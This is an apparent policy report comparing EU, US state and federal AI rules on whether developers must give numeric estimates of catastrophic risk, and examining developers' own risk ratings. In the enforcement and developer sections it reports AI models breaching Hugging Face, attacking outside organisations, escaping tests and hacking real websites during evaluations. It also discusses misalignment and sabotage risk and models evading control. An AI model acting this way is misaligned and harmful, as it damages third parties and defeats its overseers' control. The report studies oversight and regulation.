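Before putting Model X on the market, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The developer must also describe what conditions would make that justification fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead. For Model X, it might write that the justification would fail if the model could complete a network attack without human help.

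Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report the estimate, the results of its risk modelling, and its assumptions about how people will use the model. The developer must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. If it gives both as numbers, officials can see how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards. The report must also contain all the test results that bear on the risk and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials could use this material to judge whether "moderate" was a fair label, even though they can't check the label against an outcome.

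The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on sale, and the developer may remove only what national security law requires. Companies that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim one at once. The interim report must include the justification from Measure 7.2 but can omit the material from Measure 7.3, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees the risk estimate.

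Developers must update the report when something seriously undermines their justification. The Code's examples include serious incidents, near misses and an increase in the computation a model uses when it runs. For their most capable models, developers must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or they will release a better one within a month.

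The public sees much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information. A developer could give the AI Office a probability and leave it out of the published version, so the Code does little for people who want estimates mainly to inform public debate.

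### Forecasting the next tier

The Code comes closest to requiring a number in Measure 1.1(2)(c), under which a signatory must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate goes into the signatory's safety framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted within five business days of the signatory's final approval.

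For Model X, the developer might estimate a 20 percent chance of reaching its next cyber tier within six months and a 60 percent chance within a year. This is a forecast of capability, not harm, but it's much easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe because the company will know within a year whether it has such a model. The AI Office could compare forecasts with events over several releases and learn which companies tend to reach tiers sooner than they predicted. It could also use that record to judge how far to trust the same companies' other estimates, though a company that forecasts capabilities well may still be poor at forecasting attacks.

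A company may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The signatories discussed pooling their forecasts in anonymised form at a meeting on 27 March 2026. A company's forecast date for the next tier reveals something about its plans, so the company might be franker if neither competitors nor officials could trace the date back to it. Pooling would also average out some individual errors.

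But anonymity would weaken accountability, because the AI Office could not tell who had been too optimistic if the pooled forecast turned out badly wrong. Even then, with perhaps 5 to 15 companies in the pool, participants might guess who had supplied an extreme answer. The Code lets signatories take pooled forecasts "into account", which suggests that each company would still make its own estimate, informed by the pool.

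There is no public sign that the AI Office has decided on the plan. CADE's summary of the next meeting, in July, covers monitoring after release, the clauses on competitors and the copyright rules, but doesn't mention forecasts.

### Did the drafters weaken the requirement?

According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the final Code followed three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and came out more than two months late. In their statement, the chairs mention several rounds of feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, as well as "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They don't identify which measures changed as a result, so the statement is weak evidence that companies talked the drafters out of requiring numbers.

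The final design may also have come from the approach that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended in 2024, which puts capability thresholds first and uses risk estimates in support. The two are similar, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter. Someone who favours that approach could have accepted qualitative estimates from the start.

The chairs asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. A first review on that schedule would fall in mid-2027 and would be a natural time to reconsider the three permitted formats.

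### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. These powers come from Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the EU's proposed delay of its rules for high-risk AI systems does not directly affect them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

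The Commission could act against a company that made no estimate or ignored its own test results. It would struggle to penalise a signatory merely for estimating a risk as "moderate", since the Code permits that answer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission's interests include how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not mention the probabilities that companies assign to harm. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, after which it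 risks a fine.

The Commission's later questions were more closely related to risk estimates. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked outside organisations during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response. The last question closely matches Measure 3.4 of the Code, which requires signatories, including both companies, to take serious incidents into account in their estimates.

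By early December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

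The Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. Legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers such cases, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. The Code is broader in one respect, because signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development. But they promise the full assessment only before release and when later events call for an update. During development they can rely on lighter tests at points they choose. A company could therefore have followed the Code without estimating the chance that a model would break out of a test.

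If the Commission finds a failure of risk assessment, it will have to explain what an adequate assessment would have contained, and it could then say whether a label is enough. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing use and test results. Both are inputs to a risk estimate, so officials could check them even if a company never gave a probability.

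## What do US state laws and federal bills require?

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to assess catastrophic risk and publish summaries of the results, but don't require them to estimate its probability, even with a word such as "unlikely". Signatories of the EU Code must make such an estimate. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, defines acceptable safety by the probability and magnitude of harms and benefits, but doesn't require anyone to calculate them.

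### How the state laws define catastrophic risk

The state laws' threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies only to single incidents of certain kinds. The enacted text of California's SB 53, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, lists three:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
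- The model carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. It sets numeric thresholds for the severity of the harm but not for its likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". None of the laws defines "material", so one developer could set the cutoff for a mass-casualty attack at a 0.01 percent chance while another set it at 1 percent.

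A probability reported under this definition would cover less than a reader might assume. The formula that Anterola and colleagues use would count all $2 billion in damage from two thousand attacks that each cost $1 million, but no single attack would come close to the legal threshold. The definition also counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would probably exclude an attack by a gang that directs the model at each step. The invented estimate for Model X is broader than the risk these laws cover because it includes any billion-dollar cyberattack that depends on the model.

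### What developers must publish and send to the state

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three laws share a template. All three use the 10^26 compute threshold and reserve most duties for "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They differ mainly in timing, auditing and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
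|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Published with each new model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Sent to the state, normally every three months | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
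| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Numeric estimate of likelihood | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Suppose the developer of Model X is large enough for all these duties to apply. It must first publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the company sets and applies thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The company chooses these capability thresholds. The framework must also describe how the company responds to the results, uses outside assessors, and reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

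When it releases Model X, the company publishes a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company could write that Model X did not reach its cyber threshold and that it considers the remaining risk low. The California legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the law sets no standard format, so "low" can mean different things at different companies. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures, so if several developers began publishing probabilities, the others would have no legal duty to follow.

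The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect every company's summaries automatically and see how they change between models. But the act doesn't list the fields that a summary must contain, and a rating such as "low" can be machine-readable without being comparable to other ratings.

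Under these laws, a large developer can also be penalized for breaking its own published framework. If the developer of Model X wrote in its framework that it would estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe before each release, it would have to do so. The state could therefore enforce numeric estimates, but only against companies that had volunteered them, and a cautious lawyer might advise against volunteering. A company could also remove the promise later, provided that it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

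### Risk from models used inside the company

This summer, models attacked outside organisations during tests whose set-ups had not been publicly released. A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, so California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York and Illinois, a developer needs the agreement of the state office or agency to use a different schedule.

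The word "any" weakens the duty because the law requires a summary only of the assessments a company carries out, and the company's own framework determines how often it does them. A developer that assessed internal risk once a year could have nothing new to send in three quarters out of four. SB 53 also doesn't list what a summary must contain. The Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel for confidential submissions and could perhaps design a form with a space for a probability, but the statute gives it no clear power to make a company fill it in.

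These summaries are exempt from public records laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the New York office share them with other government bodies. Confidentiality might make companies more willing to include a frank figure, but the public would not see it.

### False statements about risk

The three laws prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. They exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

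The ban applies to words and numbers alike, but a number is easier to check against a company's internal records. Suppose the safety team at Model X's developer estimated a 3 percent risk and the company published 0.3 percent. If the company had no good reason for the change, a prosecutor could show that the public figure was misleading by comparing the two documents. If the company had published "low", it could argue that 3 percent is low. A misleading number is therefore legally riskier than a misleading adjective, and because the laws let companies use either form, a company that wanted to understate its risk would choose the adjective. The penalties are also small. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

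A 0.3 percent estimate made in good faith and for sound reasons should not put a company in violation of the law merely because the attack happened.

### Do the Illinois audits test the risk assessment?

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the final vote (legislative record in CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

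From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include writing and following a framework, publishing the summaries, reporting on internal use and avoiding false statements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, though the developer may require it to read the material on the developer's premises without taking copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls.

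The auditor therefore tests the risk assessment only in part. If the company promises in Model X's framework to run a hacking test before every release, the auditor checks that it ran the test, acted on the result as promised, and published an accurate summary. The act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the test was good or whether the risk is "low". If the company had promised a probability, the auditor would check that it produced one by the method it described, but wouldn't make a second estimate for comparison.

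There are two reasons to read the duty more broadly. First, the section that the auditor must check includes the ban on false statements, so an auditor who found that internal records contradicted the published risk claim would have to report it. Second, the act lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least as strict as those in Illinois. The drafters therefore seem to have believed that Illinois audits cover the assessment. But the clause that defines the audit refers only to compliance, and an auditor deciding what to sign would probably follow it. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the House passed the bill 110 to 0 on 27 May without changing the Senate's text, so the mismatch remained in the final law.

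### Could a state ask for numbers later?

New York offers the clearest route to requiring numeric risk estimates. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 gives rulemaking power to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency.

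A rule requiring developers to state a probability for each catastrophic risk would fit that wording reasonably well. Companies would object that the clause's examples, such as information after an incident and copies of frameworks, are things a developer already has, whereas this rule would make it create something new. They would also point out that the office may only "consider" such requirements. The office could weaken the first objection by requiring developers to disclose only numeric estimates they have already made, though companies could avoid that rule by not making any.

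The March amendment also removed something close to a risk limit. The earlier version barred large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, which notes that the law did not define "unreasonable risk". To apply that rule, a company or court would have had to judge how likely the harm was and what likelihood was too high. The amended act has no such ban, so New York now requires companies to describe their risks but does not limit those risks.

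California's agencies have less authority. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. The Illinois agency can recommend changes of any kind in its annual report, first due by January 2029, but the legislature would have to pass them.

### The FRONTIER Act's test for acceptable risk

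In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (*FRONTIER Act*). It copies much of what state laws require, including published frameworks, transparency reports, quarterly summaries of internal-use risk and a yearly compliance audit. It also adds a standard that no state law has, under which safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

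The natural way to apply that test is to multiply. If a benefit worth B has probability p_B, and a catastrophe that costs C has probability p_C, the safeguards are acceptable when

p_B × B > p_C × C,

with further terms on each side for other benefits and other catastrophes. Say that Model X has a 90 percent chance of producing $20 billion in benefits, which makes an expected benefit of $18 billion, and that the worst plausible cyberattack would cost $1 trillion. If the attack has a 1 percent probability, the expected loss is $10 billion and Model X passes. If the probability is 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. The result changes at 1.8 percent. An assessor who knew only that the attack was "unlikely" could not tell which side of that line Model X was on.

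The bill's wording lets an assessor consider probability without writing down a figure, as judges and juries do in negligence cases. A well-known formula from 1947 compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident times the loss, and courts often cite it but seldom put numbers in it. Words are also enough when either the benefits or the risks clearly outweigh the other, as with a very useful model that poses a remote danger. But the strongest frontier models may have both large benefits and large risks, and an assessor would need figures to compare them.

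Even with figures, the test would be hard to apply as written. The bill doesn't specify a period, a baseline, or how to compare dollars with lives. It also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so an assessor could weigh profits for the developer's customers against deaths among people who never used the model.

A company could pass the test even if the absolute risk were high. If Model X's expected benefit were $180 billion instead of $18 billion, the tolerable probability of a trillion-dollar attack would rise from 1.8 to 18 percent. The test also doesn't require a company to take cheap precautions once the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the probability of the attack from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the expected loss from $10 billion to $1 billion. Model X passes without it, because $18 billion already exceeds $10 billion. Under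 the principle British nuclear regulators use, the developer would have to add the safeguard, because its cost is tiny compared with the reduction in risk.

### Who would have to do the calculation?

As introduced, the bill would not require developers to report numeric estimates of catastrophic risk. They would have to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but the bill doesn't prescribe a form for them or require developers to estimate benefits. It does refer to the "risk thresholds" in a developer's framework, but these are thresholds for deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability, so a company could satisfy that provision with a test score.

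The test is for outside assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes it as the benchmark for their work. Each IVO report must contain a detailed assessment of whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, the methods used, any failures found and the corrections needed. An IVO could meet these requirements without giving numeric estimates. To apply the test properly, it would also need an estimate of benefits, which it would have to make itself or request from the developer.

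The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines only as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The Secretary must explain the finding in writing. If the Commerce Department has published methods for making such findings, the Secretary must also apply them in a technical assessment, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any. The decision doesn't depend on the model's benefits or on a stated probability.

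Rules issued under the FRONTIER Act could fill the gap. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks and IVO assessments and could prescribe report formats. A rule that every IVO report include a probability and a severity for each catastrophic risk would have a good basis in the definition of acceptable mitigation, which includes both. Opponents could answer that the rulemaking power is described as "narrow" in the Trahan summary, and that rules for assessments must take best practice into account, which now seldom includes numeric estimates. The bill would still give a federal official a better legal argument for requiring numbers than any state official now has.

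This flexibility partly answers a criticism of SB 53 as a national model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree on the change, so agencies need the power to set and enforce standards. If that is right, agencies should set the method for estimating risk by rule, so they can revise it as methods improve.

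### Licensed verification organisations

Only "very large" developers need an IVO. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The developer hires the IVO, but the Under Secretary licenses it after checking that it is independent of the AI industry and that its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods are adequate. The Under Secretary could license one IVO that proposes numeric risk modelling and another that doesn't, and developers could then choose either.

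The bill would also require all large developers to undergo an audit much like the one in Illinois, but the IVO assessment goes further. An auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, for internal use as well as public release. The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion of the plan. If the IVO learns something that overturns an earlier finding, it must file a supplementary report within a week. If it finds that a model's safeguards fail the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

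The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the closest the bill comes to requiring a second estimate. Officials must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have had inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This sanction would be hard to apply without numeric estimates. If a model led to a catastrophic attack, the IVO that approved it could argue that the attack had been very unlikely and that the benefits had outweighed the risk. That argument would not be credible if the IVO had stated a 0.1 percent probability for each of 20 models and two had led to catastrophes.

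The federal bill's rule on false statements is narrower than the states'. It covers a developer that "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression in a transparency report. California's law doesn't mention knowledge and excuses only statements that were both honest and reasonable, so a careless understatement could break it. But the maximum federal penalty is much higher, at $1 million for each day a violation continues.

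### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy, rather than developers, would run a testing programme to collect data on how likely an advanced AI system is to cause incidents such as loss of control or use as a weapon. Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, including a model's code and weights, and could not release a model without complying.

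This bill would not require developers to estimate anything. The department might not have to produce a probability either, since it could collect data on likelihood by recording how often a model evades its controls in a test. Such a test result is only one input to an estimate of real-world harm. However, a government that ran its own tests on every frontier model could question a developer's figure much more effectively than one that received a summary every three months.

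### Status after the November 2026 elections

The state laws remain valid. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315's framework and audit duties follow in 2028.

Both federal bills will lapse if they have not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November and will control which bills advance in the next Congress. Each bill has a Republican lead sponsor, but Blumenthal co-wrote the Senate bill and Trahan's office published the text and summary of the FRONTIER Act, so both efforts could continue under Democratic control.

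A new version of the FRONTIER Act would also affect the states. The July text prohibits them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Trahan summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although a state could argue that a law already in force is not "new". A state rule requiring developers to report a probability would be this kind of disclosure law. New York's office could therefore lose the chance to require numbers before using it, and the Under Secretary would decide whether to require them.

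## Do developers already put numbers on catastrophic risk?

Frontier developers mostly rate catastrophic risk in words. The many numbers they publish describe how large a harm must be to count as severe, or how a model performed on a test. Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer rating risk in words because it regularly publishes reports that rate its overall level of risk.

### Anthropic's ratings

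Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it would publish Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a new report comes out every three to six months. For each way its models could cause a catastrophe, the company must analyse the "remaining absolute risk", or the risk after safeguards. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, much as the FRONTIER Act would ask outside assessors to do. The policy doesn't require a probability for any of this, and Anthropic has given its overall ratings in words.

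In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk for Mythos Preview, released in April, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a model with access to important systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November.

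These ratings show that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but not by how much. The April increase stayed within "very low", so that label covers at least two levels of risk. The label also doesn't show why the rating changed in August. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Its best guess may have stayed the same while the worst plausible case became worse. A numeric estimate with a range would have shown this, for example by going from 0.05 percent (range: 0.01 to 0.2 percent) to 0.05 percent (range: 0.01 to 2 percent), to use invented figures.

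### A formula with words in place of numbers

The reasoning behind the August rating has the structure of a numeric estimate. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic treats risk as expected harm and considers three kinds of misalignment:

- problems that the company already knows about
- unknown problems that would show up in a wide range of situations, which it calls "pervasive"
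- unknown problems that would show up only in particular situations

For each kind, the expected harm is

p × h × u,

where p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, h is the harm it would cause, and u is the fraction of that harm that the company would fail to prevent.

Anthropic then fills in the formula with words. It considers severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about "very unlikely", and thinks catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader could reasonably take these phrases to mean that p is 0.1 percent and u is 30 percent, and another that p is 5 percent and u is 45 percent. The first reader would expect 0.03 percent of the potential harm and the second 2.25 percent, which is 75 times as much.

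Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. This is a fair objection to false precision, but it also applies to verbal ratings, since Anthropic needed some rough idea of p and u to conclude that the total was "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's individual claims about these three kinds of misalignment pointed to "very low", and the company chose the higher rating out of caution.

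### The wording of the other frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds at the capabilities where a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Its first threshold for biological and similar weapons and its cyber threshold use the same "expected harm" wording, which implies a calculation that neither spells out.

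Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a potentially catastrophic attack. This resembles the but-for test, and it could leave out a model that makes an attack easier when other tools would also have sufficed. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI's framework refers to "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". It relies more on benchmark scores than most other frameworks do, but those scores don't estimate the probability of harm.

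### Severity without probability

OpenAI can define severe harm in casualties and dollars without giving a probability because those figures only determine which harms its framework covers. The company then asks which capabilities would "meaningfully" increase the risk of such a harm, tests for them, and adds safeguards until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The acceptable probability depends on how the company interprets those two adverbs, so a company that tolerated a 1 percent yearly chance of thousands of deaths could use the same text as one that tolerated 0.001 percent.

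Anthropic's policy has the same gap. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that people misusing a model "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This is a limit on marginal risk, but it uses the word "significantly" instead of a number. If the yearly chance of a biological attack were 0.2 percent, an increase to 0.21 percent might be insignificant and an increase to 0.4 percent might be significant, but the policy gives no threshold for judging increases in between.

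Anthropic is also less specific about severity. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately avoids any statutory definition. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it means events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that killed 60 people could be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but fall far short of one in Anthropic's sense. Anthropic handles the California definition in a separate compliance document, so the "low" in its Risk Report doesn't refer to catastrophic risk as California defines it.

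Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. In 2026 the company dropped its promise to reach an acceptable absolute level of risk whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If the 2023 policy had given a figure for "acceptable", readers could now check how far the company's tolerance has moved.

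### Numbers about tests and safeguards

Anthropic's most precise threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two normally would, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

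People still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, even though it is exactly defined. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That may not be exactly what the policy measures, but it's close enough that Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Even a clear answer would not give the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on what people and models do with faster research.

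Test scores are even further from a probability. In August, Anthropic reported how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and Model 2, an internal model the company doesn't plan to release, scored 62.8 percent. These percentages don't measure how close a model is to causing a disaster, or necessarily even how close it is to the threshold.

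In a biology exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons, but wanted to know what score would have put it above. Without such a cutoff, Anthropic's staff have to judge what the numbers mean.

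Some figures describe safeguards that failed. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That figure measures exposure, and a risk estimate would also require estimating how many of the contractors wanted a weapon and how much the model could have helped them.

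Mowshowitz also cites 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, including three in which they hacked real websites. That rate, about one in 47,000, is one of the few figures here that measure how often real harm happened. However, these were cybersecurity tests, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different, and none of the three break-ins was a catastrophe.

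| What the number measures | Example | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a harm | Thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI |
| Size of a harm | At least as bad as COVID-19, for novel weapons | Anthropic |
| Limit on capability | AI progress at twice its normal speed | Anthropic |
| Test result | 62.8 percent on substituting for researchers | Anthropic |
| Failed safeguard | 133 million exchanges without bioweapon filters | Anthropic |
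| Acceptable probability of catastrophe | None stated | Anthropic, OpenAI |

### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

Developers say the science is too young for fixed numbers. Microsoft uses qualitative capability thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while methods of assessing AI risk are still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or what safeguards will be enough. It admits that this flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

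An early version of Anthropic's policy included a numeric safety margin, a sixfold buffer to allow for the scaling up of models. In October 2024 the company reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and "rough predictions". It added that quantitative predictions "may become necessary" in future. This supports the developers' case, because a number gives little protection if nobody can test against it.

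Google DeepMind maps the main paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one. Another advantage of this method is that if a model lacks those capabilities, the company can rule out that path without estimating how many people would want to take it.

This works well only while models stay below the thresholds. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and OpenAI's Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. For those models, safety depends on how often the safeguards fail and how much harm follows, and capability tests measure neither. Capability judgments are also sometimes uncertain. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than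 we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### How many developers state a risk tolerance?

Nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 used capability thresholds. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) received a D- or an F, and the Index advised each of them to publish a full framework.

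The main findings of the Index don't include a count of companies that quantify their risk tolerance. They describe the five leading frameworks as ones that "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", which suggests that some have them, but a quantitative threshold can be a test score rather than a probability of harm. The Index advised Anthropic, which had the best grade, to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable and tie them to levels of risk. Together with OpenAI's zero in SaferAI's evaluation, these recommendations suggest that none of the nine companies has published the probability of catastrophe it would accept.

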